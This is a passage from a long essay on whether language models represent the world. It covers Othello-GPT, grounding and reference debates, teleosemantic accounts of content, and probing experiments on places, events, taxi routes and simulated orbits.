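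The impossible boards are the most impressive part of the experiment. The model cannot have seen these positions in training, so it cannot have been recalling what usually followed them. Its predictions depended on the state of the squares encoded in its activations, even when that state did not match the moves in its input.

### Many local rules

According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that work independently and sometimes conflict. One rule might apply only when somebody has just played on a particular square and two particular neighbours are occupied. The model adds up the results of many such rules, and the total is usually right. A programmer could instead write a short procedure that, for a disc played on any square, looks along each of the eight directions for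 a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether such models are consistent. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and a model that tracks the board correctly should allow the same continuations after both. A model trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games often did not, even though it rarely predicted an illegal move. Good players avoid most of the moves that the rules allow, so a model has less opportunity to learn from their games which positions are equivalent.

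In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the work with seven models of different designs, including versions of Llama and Mistral. All of them learned the game. Their internal features matched the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and were similar from one model to another, so the original result was not peculiar to one small network. These comparisons provide more evidence about what information the models carry than about how they use it. The experiments on altered boards remain the better evidence of how they use it.

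### Whether Othello-GPT meets Ramsey's demand

Othello-GPT's states for the 64 squares work together to produce its output. Whether a disc on D4 makes a move at B4 legal depends on what is on C4 and on the other squares around B4. The model predicts well because the whole pattern of states matches the arrangement of discs, and when researchers make the pattern match a different arrangement, it predicts well for that one. Explaining its success therefore requires citing the match, as it did for the groove but not for the rods. A follower of Ramsey could describe the model as 64 separate firing pins, each set by earlier moves and each influencing the output, but that description leaves out how the states work together.

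The pattern can also be wrong. Training kept the states that helped to predict legal moves, and they help only when they match the board produced by the moves so far. If the state for D4 indicates "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, it is wrong by that standard, and the model will tend to predict illegal moves. Barenholtz, who mentions that other researchers see a model of the world in the Othello result, could still say that the states are only cues for the next move. But they would be unusual cues, because the same state for D4 favours different moves depending on the state of the other squares.

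The local rules do not change this verdict, because a mapmaker who works by rules of thumb still produces a map. They do make the model less reliable in positions where the rules conflict. A stricter objection concerns the form of the representation. The shape of the groove steers the toy car, but in Othello-GPT, much of the information about which squares lie in a line may be in the weights that read the states, rather than in relations among the states themselves. The states would then be closer to a written list of where the discs are than to a map. I would still count them as meeting Ramsey's demand, because a list can also stand in for a board, and the model succeeds because its states do so.

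Millière and Buckner call a structure of this sort a world model in a minimal sense, meaning that it preserves the relations in a domain and the system's success depends on it. They add that many cognitive scientists require more, such as the ability to try out possible futures before acting. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT looks several moves ahead. Its training did not require this, since it only had to predict the next move, and in one version of the training games nobody was trying to win.

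Othello also differs from most of what people write about because the moves completely determine the board. A model given the moves therefore has enough information to work out where the discs are. Sentences about Paris do not completely determine what the city is like, and some of them are false. The random Othello games also had no physical board, since a program generated them by applying the rules.

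## 2020–2026: whether text alone can connect a model to the world

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they reasoned that a system could not learn from any amount of it what people intend to communicate.

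### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other by underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot observe either island, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, summarises their conclusion that the octopus has access only to linguistic form, and that its responses therefore remain disconnected from what the speakers discuss.

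The bear is the weakest part of the example. It amounts to a prediction about behaviour, and current language models give usable advice about bears and sticks because their training text covers far more than two islanders' messages. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader supplies the meaning of the advice. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they thought such a system could not learn meaning however large it became. Their argument then depends on the claim that text doesn't determine what its words are about, much as Locke thought no description conveys the taste of a pineapple.

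Whether text alone can connect a model to the world may depend on whether the question is about the model's words or its internal states. A sentence in a phrase book means something in English, although the book has no internal states that represent anything. A frog's brain cells may represent prey, although frogs have no words. A model's words could likewise mean something even if its internal states represented nothing, and the reverse is also possible.

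### Words that inherit their reference

In lectures in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses. Parents name a baby, and other people learn the name from them and pass it on. Someone at the far end of the chain can talk about the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, or while having false beliefs about him.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. The people who wrote a model's training text were using words to refer to things, so the model's words may have the right history to refer too. If ants happened to trace "Paris is in France" in sand, the marks would not be about the city because nothing in their history connects them to it, whereas the word "Paris" in a model's output does have such a history. Like Putnam's conversing machine, a model cannot see Paris or touch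 an apple. But as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out, this rules out reference only if reference requires the human kind of contact with the world.

One of Kripke's conditions for referring with a name seems to exclude language models. A person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, and is no longer talking about the emperor. If a language model has no intentions, it can't meet the condition either.

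Jessica Pepp replied in 2025 that intentions are not what secures reference, and Steffen Koch has also defended a Kripkean argument that language models can refer. The aardvark example supports the condition less than it seems to, because it shows that a new intention can break a chain, but not that every link needs an intention. People often repeat a name without thinking about whom the last speaker meant, and they still refer to that person. Kripke could say that they tacitly intend to refer to the same person. But it is hard to say what a tacit intention involves beyond a settled tendency to use the word as others do, and a model has that tendency.

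A chain can pass on only names that somebody has already used. In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued that models also introduce new names for new things. Suppose a model writes a program, calls one part of it "Marlow", and later explains that Marlow contains a mistake. If nobody had used that name for that part before, the name cannot have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggested that models could refer in such cases if they had beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of inheritance might say that a description, such as "the part that sorts the addresses", fixed what "Marlow" refers to, and that the words in the description inherited their meanings from earlier use. But introducing a name this way means stipulating what it will stand for, which seems to need an intention more than repeating a name does.

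### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that the outputs of language models are meaningless because models cannot plausibly have those intentions. This argument does not rest on a model's lack of contact with things.

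Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees a sports bat stuck in a window and mistakes it for the animal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they take her to mean a sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, what she said depends on what she had in mind, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

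They then extend the point to all words. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean a car's storage space in Britain, so even which conventions a speaker is following depends on her intentions. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and on its own belongs to none of them.

The sentence "Paris is in France" is ambiguous too, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A speaker's intention determines which city she is describing, but on this view there is no fact about which city the sentence describes when a model prints it. Readers will think of the French capital and may learn something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs.

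Sita's case is good evidence that an intention can override the audience's interpretation, but weaker evidence that nothing else could determine the meaning when there is no intention. Suppose a model continues the sentence about the bat by describing its wings, and researchers find a pattern of activations that caused it to write about wings rather than cricket. That pattern would separate the two senses of "bat", which is part of what Sita's thought does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it is an intention. One of their reasons is that a model trained on text has no information about the things its words refer to, which is a claim about its internal states. The dispute about words therefore depends partly on what those states represent.

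### Meaning from relations among concepts

In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models may already capture much of what matters to meaning. They held that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, known as its conceptual role, and that reference is not essential. For example, people can understand the word "phlogiston" although it refers to nothing. A model that writes "Paris is in France" can also infer that a flight from Paris to Tokyo leaves France, and that Paris is not in Belgium. On a conceptual-role theory, such connections help make the model's internal state a concept of Paris.

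The usual objection is that this makes meaning holistic. If every connection contributes to the meaning of "Paris", then two people who disagree about anything to do with the city mean different things by the word, and a model means something different by it after an update. If only some connections count, a defender of the theory has to specify which. A defender can require only that roles be similar, not identical. But comparing two people's roles for "Paris" requires first matching up their other concepts, which also get their meanings from roles.

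Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the relations within a network of representations do not show whether it fits the actual world, because indefinitely many networks are coherent. A long series of fantasy novels could describe an invented capital, its river and its neighbours as coherently as guidebooks describe Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that these relations may be enough for a word like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, but not for "Paris", which refers to a city.

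Inferentialists explain meaning by the social practice of giving and assessing reasons, not by internal states. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) finds that this approach suits language models because it treats truth and reference as parts of the practice of using language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from similar premises but argues that a model that does not take part in the practice comes no closer to meaning by acquiring richer representations, because only people determine which of its errors matter. This claim is plausible for the public meaning of sentences but less plausible for every kind of representation, since frogs presumably represent the world without giving reasons.

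### Why "it only predicts tokens" does not settle the matter

Millière and Buckner reject as a "redescription fallacy" the common sceptical argument that a language model cannot represent the world because it only predicts the next token. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models can learn to represent their input in ways not reducible to their training objective.

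Suppose someone trains a network on printed tide tables for one port and then asks it to predict next year's table. Memorising the old tables would not give it the right heights for new dates. To do well, it must calculate something like the sum of oscillations that Kelvin's machine computed with pulleys. The network would still only be predicting digits, but it would predict them by a calculation that matches the motion of the sea.

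The objection fails because a system's training goal does not determine what the system develops to meet it. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it has produced eyes. But this does not show that the network's states are about the sea rather than printed tables. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training teaches a model that "Paris" occurs with "France", which is a pattern in how people write about the world rather than in the world itself. The two patterns are linked, because where Paris is partly explains what people write. A theory of content must specify whether this is the right kind of link to make the model's states about the world.

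### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that they first circulated their paper in April 2023. It revives Harnad's symbol grounding problem for systems that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Their question is whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. In the paper they distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding:

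- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as a map of Paris is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of perception and movement. "Football" might be linked to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, as "bachelor" is linked to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which people in a conversation reach a shared understanding of what they are talking about.
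- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, such as the medical rules in MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. If "football" is linked to an image of a pitch, something still has to make the image about a pitch. They apply this criticism to Harnad's solution of building symbols on sensory representations. This may be slightly unfair, since Harnad also expected a system to learn its categories from the consequences of miscategorizing things. But they could reply that the learning, not the sensory form of the representations, would then ground the symbols.

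They propose two conditions for referential grounding, drawn from theories of content like Dretske's and Shea's. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carried that information.

Text seems able to satisfy the condition about information, because people write about things they have dealt with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that a model's causal links to the world all pass through earlier uses of language, but so do people's links to many things they talk about. Most people know of quarks and ancient cities only through what others have told them. But a text-only model depends on such links for everything.

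The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the token that actually comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can also have a further function, which it serves by helping with prediction. Their clearest evidence comes from training on human preferences.

Suppose a model produces two answers, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Belgium", and judges choose the more truthful one. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. After many such comparisons on many subjects, the internal states that survive are those that help the model give truthful answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states have the function of carrying information about the facts. The model can still make mistakes, because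 a state can fail to perform its function.

Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training should determine whether a model has intentionality, when models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and content are separate matters, since simple organisms can have states with content. This is right, but a related difficulty remains. Post-training may leave many states much as they were after pretraining, so the argument requires that a state can gain a function by being kept for a new reason. This happens in biology. Feathers probably first kept animals warm and later gained the function of helping them fly.

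Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough to connect a model to the world. Because each state of the world can be described in many ways, tracking the state can take fewer resources than memorising the descriptions, and training favours efficient predictors. Their main example is the board in Othello-GPT, and they expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

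Coelho Mollo and Millière's view has an odd consequence. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and preference training, and another happens to reach exactly the same weights through pretraining alone. The two would always behave alike, but on this view, states that got their content from preference training in the first model would lack that content in the second. Someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts will find this hard to accept, though any theory that bases content on history has some consequence of this kind.

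### Facts, or what people believe about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also starts from teleosemantics but concludes that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning makes a model's states about the world. It argues that pretrained states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which pieces of text tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings.

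When a model writes "Paris is in France", the internal state that leads to "France" could represent at least three things: that "France" tends to follow "Paris is in", that people believe Paris is in France, or that Paris is in France. All three are true, so the model's success with this sentence does not show which one the state represents.

If most writers and judges believed Paris was in Belgium, pretraining and preference training would both favour the internal state that leads a model to answer "Belgium". That state would be right about the text and about what people believe, but wrong about the city. A frog that strikes at a pellet gets no food, whatever anyone thinks, but a model that repeats a common mistake gets the same reward as one that states a fact. This is a strong reason to doubt that preference training gives a state the function of tracking facts. Cojocariu (2026) makes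 a similar criticism in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, saying that the selection history of language models derives its connection with the world from human raters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reasonably reply that people believe Paris is in France because it is, and many of them have been there. The city's location therefore helps to explain why judges approved one answer and not the other. If the content must stop at the judges' beliefs, it is hard to see why it should not stop sooner, at the buttons they pressed. This is the distance problem again, and appealing to the nearest cause did not solve it in the frog's case.

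Shea's theory suggests a way to choose, by assigning the content that best explains how a system succeeds at its task. If judges check answers against reliable sources, the facts explain much of which answers they approve, but if they approve whatever sounds familiar, the judges' beliefs explain it better. So the same round of training might select some states for tracking facts and others for tracking popular opinion. For "Paris is in France", the evidence doesn't seem to favor either content, because almost everyone who could have judged the answer was right about it.

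*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts that a structural match between a model's states and the world gives those states content only if the model exploits the match. Researchers have looked for such matches in the maps of places that models learn from text. Even a perfect match would leave open whether the model's task involved the places or only sentences about them.

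In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as an instrument that people use, like a city map. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone uses it to navigate Brussels, because norms for its proper use determine what it represents. Ruyant applies the same standard to language models and concludes that they represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers choose. This may be right about the model as a whole, but it concerns derived intentionality, and a state inside the model could still have another content of its own.

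The ICML paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to have abilities that matter in the world, including understanding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more optimistic about representation. It holds that there is strong evidence, by the leading theories, that activations refer to things and can be true or false.

### Tasks that can be checked, and tools

Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs that pass tests. As part of their argument, Bender and Koller had held that a model trained on Java programs without their outputs could not learn what the programs do. Training that runs each program and rewards the right output supplies what was missing. Whether a program works does not depend on what anyone believes about it, so if most programmers misunderstand a command, a model that shares their mistake will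 fail the test.

If states persist because they help programs work, there is therefore a stronger case that they are about what the programs do than if they persist because of preference training. People choose the tests but do not rate each answer, so passing them is closer to the frog's success at catching food. One difference is that tests can be badly designed, and a state might then persist because it exploits a flaw in them.

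This kind of training does less to connect "Paris is in France" to the world. A computer would normally check that answer against a key someone had written, so the reward would depend on the key rather than the city. To reward accuracy about the location, training would have to include something like sending a vehicle to Paris and recording whether it arrived.

Some robots already learn in this way on a smaller scale. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent models that learn from images, language, and the robot's bodily states and actions. Some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully, for example by moving an object to the right place. Training on images is not enough by itself. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason why that task would select for states that track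 anything beyond what the matching requires.

Giving a model a tool after training is different from training it with one. Reynolds distinguishes between corrections a model inherits from its training text and those it can still receive. If a bridge in Paris closes after training ends, a model relying only on its fixed weights cannot detect the closure, but one that can look up current reports may discover its mistake. In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same content whether it comes from a properly tested instrument or from a model that has learned which numbers sound right, but only the instrument's result comes with checks that could reveal an error.

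Tools therefore help a system correct itself, but they don't automatically change what its internal states are about. They could if developers also rewarded the model for using the tools' results well, because the results would then affect which states persist. Tools also make it harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to another component, or to the whole arrangement over time.

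### What no text predictor can learn to separate

If a difference in the world makes no difference to what anyone writes, a model cannot learn to detect it from text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, defines this limit exactly. Let P_w(· | c) be the probabilities of each possible next token after a passage c, when the world is in state w. Two states w₁ and w₂ are linguistically equivalent if

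P_w₁(· | c) = P_w₂(· | c) for every passage c.

For example, suppose the door of a town's café is red in one state of the world and green in the other, and the two states are equally likely. Everyone who writes about the town is colour-blind and guesses, so in both states "The café door is" continues with "red" or "green" equally often. If nothing else that anyone writes depends on the colour, the two states are linguistically equivalent. A model trained on everything ever written about the town would have no way to determine the door's colour, although a visitor with normal colour vision could see it.

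Now suppose that the writers can see the colour and get it right 90 per cent of the time. A predictor that treats the two states as one can do no better than to give each colour a probability of 0.5, which costs it 1 bit per prediction on average. A predictor that separates them can give the right colour a probability of 0.9, and its average cost is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Separating the states therefore saves about 0.53 bits. Dalla Riva proves a general result of this kind. If X is the model's internal code for the state of the world W, C is the passage so far and Y is the next token, the lowest average cost that a predictor using that code can achieve is

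H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor were given the state of the world, which is 0.47 bits when the writers can see the door. The second is the uncertainty added by treating different states as the same, which is 0.53 bits if the code merges red and green. In the colour-blind town, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so training does not favour separating the states.

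The result describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it. If the door comes up in only one prediction in a million, separating the colours saves about half a millionth of a bit per prediction. Dalla Riva expects a bias toward simple internal codes to remove distinctions that save so little.

The result does not settle the dispute about content either. A code that separates red doors from green ones also separates two patterns of writing, and the formula does not distinguish between these descriptions. Linguistic equivalence also does not prevent reference. In 1750 nobody's writing depended on whether the lakes contained H₂O or Putnam's XYZ, so no reader could have used text to tell which it was. If Putnam was right, people on Earth were still talking about H₂O.

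## 2018–2026: evidence about places, objects and events

A network trained on photographs can pick up differences that nobody writes down, so it is closer to Locke's learner than a language model is. In Locke's account of abstraction, a general idea leaves out whatever differs between particular things. This works badly for triangles, which differ in all their angles and side lengths. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none of these at once", and Berkeley answered that he could form no such idea. In 2018, and at greater length in a 2023 book, the American philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that image networks carry out the abstraction that Locke described but could not explain.

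### From many triangles to one category

Buckner's main examples are convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position (i, j) it computes

z(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b)

where w stands for the weights and x for the brightness of each point. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a high value wherever a bright area meets a dark one along a vertical edge. Pooling then divides the results into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If a block contains 0, 0, 7 and 0, and the edge moves slightly so that it contains 0, 7, 0 and 0, pooling passes on 7 both times.

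The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled results, so it can respond to two edges that meet at a corner. Because it combines edges at several angles, it can respond to both sharp and blunt corners. After more layers, a unit may respond to three corners joined by straight sides, whatever their size or position. The network has transformed many different pictures of triangles until they produce similar activations, separate from those that squares produce, rather than removing the angles from a single picture. The category is a region in the space of possible activations, and a right-angled triangle and an equilateral one are different points in that region. This answers Berkeley, since no single image has to be both.

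Engineers who build a convolutional network decide in advance that the same filter applies everywhere in an image and that small shifts do not matter. The network therefore never has to learn that a triangle on the left has the same shape as one on the right. The psychologist Gary Marcus counts this built-in assumption as innate knowledge. Buckner replies that empiricists rejected innate ideas, not innate faculties. That is true of Locke, and the filters do start with random weights, but treating position as irrelevant is still an assumption about the world. It would be a poor one for a table of figures, where a number's meaning depends on its column.

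Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, give Buckner some support. They cut an image into patches and have much less built in about position than convolutional networks do. They did worse than those networks after training on about a million images, but better after about 300 million. Experience could replace most of what engineers had built in, though this took far more labelled pictures than a child sees.

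It is harder to say what such a network has abstracted. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of cats with the skin texture of elephants. People identified them as cats, but networks trained on a standard collection of photographs usually classified them as elephants. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so training had rewarded the networks equally for using either. After training on pictures with misleading textures, a network relied much more on shape. The frog raised the same problem, since flies and small dark things went together in its pond, but here researchers could separate shape from texture and find out which one the network used.

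### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained only on text represent where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion weights, and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations. For places left out of the probe's training, the probe on the largest model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. It accounted for 86 per cent for places in the United States but only 36 per cent for places within New York City, most of them obscure. Probes also recovered the years in which historical figures died (84 per cent of the variation) and the dates of newspaper headlines (75 per cent).

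A probe could draw such a map even if the model had no coordinates. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn, for example, to assign every French place the latitude of central France. The result would look like a decent map of the world, but its geometry would come from the coordinates the researchers used to train the probe.

To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then tested them on places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence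 that the model has spatial features of its own, and they admit that a hierarchy of regional features could also explain it.

The evidence that Llama-2 uses these features was weaker still. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found single units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Holding one of these units at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film or book. Setting another to zero made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. But the passages they list for the space units are the ones where predictions worsened most, and they never altered the model's representation of a city's location to check whether its answers about distances changed.

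Later experiments tested whether models use their internal representations of places. In 2023, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for a city's name away from the values that matched its real coordinates. Two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then did markedly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the right values helped only a little. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active as the model arrived at "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an internal state that stood for Texas, but the experiment did not involve coordinates.

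In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan and colleagues (2025) identified directions in a model's activations that corresponded to directions in space between objects described in a text. They then shifted the activations along these directions to see whether the model's description of the layout would change to match. It changed to match in all 100 attempts for each of "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 of 100 for "right". The overall rate across relations was 74.3 per cent. The method works even if the objects don't exist, so the experiment concerns how a model keeps track of a scene in a text.

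### Improbable and impossible events

At the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Michael Lepori and colleagues presented a study of how language models represent different kinds of events, such as improbable ones (cooling a drink with snow) and impossible ones (cooling it with fire). They averaged a model's activations for sentences about one kind of event and subtracted the average for another kind. The resulting vectors could be used to sort new sentences more reliably than earlier work had suggested models could. The vectors also appeared in a consistent order as models became more capable.

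People seldom write about either kind of event, so a model that tracked only how often such sentences occur would have little to separate them by. The vectors also helped to predict finer differences in how people classified the events. But that makes it hard to tell whether the model tracks what can happen or what people think can happen, a problem that also arose with "Paris is in France". A better test would use events that most people misjudge, such as hot water freezing faster than cold under some conditions, if that really happens.

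### A taxi driver without a map?

Predicting legal moves is a poor test of whether a model has a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

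Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using a digital street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" and "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

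The researchers then used two further measures:

- Compression is the consistency test that they also used on Othello, applied here to two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01.
- Distinction takes routes that end in different situations. Some continuations are legal after one and not after the other, and the measure records how many of these the network separates correctly.

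A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on compression, and the others scored 0.10 or less.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their method added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones, but the map still had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Random errors alone could not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely. Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing one in ten cut it to 6 per cent. Detours affected the random-walk network much less, but only 51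 per cent of its routes were valid when they replaced three turns in four.

### What the taxi network had inside

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection. To test whether the network used these directions, they chose cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but on a different side. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so in only 8 per cent of trials when they used directions for random intersections.

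They tested the streets by activating an intersection, feeding the network a turn, and measuring which intersection's activity grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, this was the intersection at the other end. They also found that part of the network's activations, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

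The routes looked so bad because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where their directions overlap. When the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal at that wrong intersection. Such errors were more likely on Vafa and colleagues' test routes, whose endpoints were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. In the 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations still gave the correct shared intersection at the point where the test began, and the errors came later in the routes.

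These slips are some of the clearest known cases of misrepresentation in a trained network. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection was the most active one, and removing its activity roughly halved the probability of an illegal turn. The network had represented the taxi as being somewhere it wasn't, and acted accordingly. Most slips did no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so confusing one with another often leaves the next turn legal.

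The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Continually strengthening the correct position raised success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, so 28 per cent of attempts still failed. The study is also a preprint, and it gives evidence of a faithful map only in the network trained on random walks. The table lists its results alongside the earlier measures.

| Training routes | Compression (Vafa and colleagues) | Distinction, recall (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections a probe can read reliably (Beckmann and colleagues) | Turns for which a probe finds the next intersection (Beckmann and colleagues) |
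|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The network that was best at finding shortest routes had one of the worst maps. Shortest routes use few of the possible turns, much as Othello champions use few of the legal moves, so a network can predict these routes without learning where the other turns lead. The training target also matters. Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. They also used a narrower network and easier test routes, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two networks of this narrower size, the extra target raised the success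 rate of the probe for streets from 82 to 95 per cent.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could make the same step. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

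F = G m₁m₂ / r²

for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers. It found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and one of these made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with no mention of distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

The network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but it could still have represented something about planets. Kepler's ellipses represent planets' orbits without specifying a force, and the network may have learned something like them. Or it may have learned only a set of local rules for continuing a curve.

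*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to assumptions the network lacked before training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate tokens, so the untrained network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. The paper proposes building in three assumptions, including that space is smooth, and reports that this repairs the failures. If so, the case resembles image recognition, where a network with few built-in assumptions needs far more training data to learn how positions relate to one another.

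Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Networks often treated different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. The earlier Othello experiments showed that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to predict moves, but these results limit how far that finding extends, because a network can depend on a record for one task and make little use of it for another.

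### Places, or talk about places

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks whether a model's later computations respond to the relations that make up a match between the model and the world. Williams also asks whether that match explains the model's success, or whether a match with the text explains it better.

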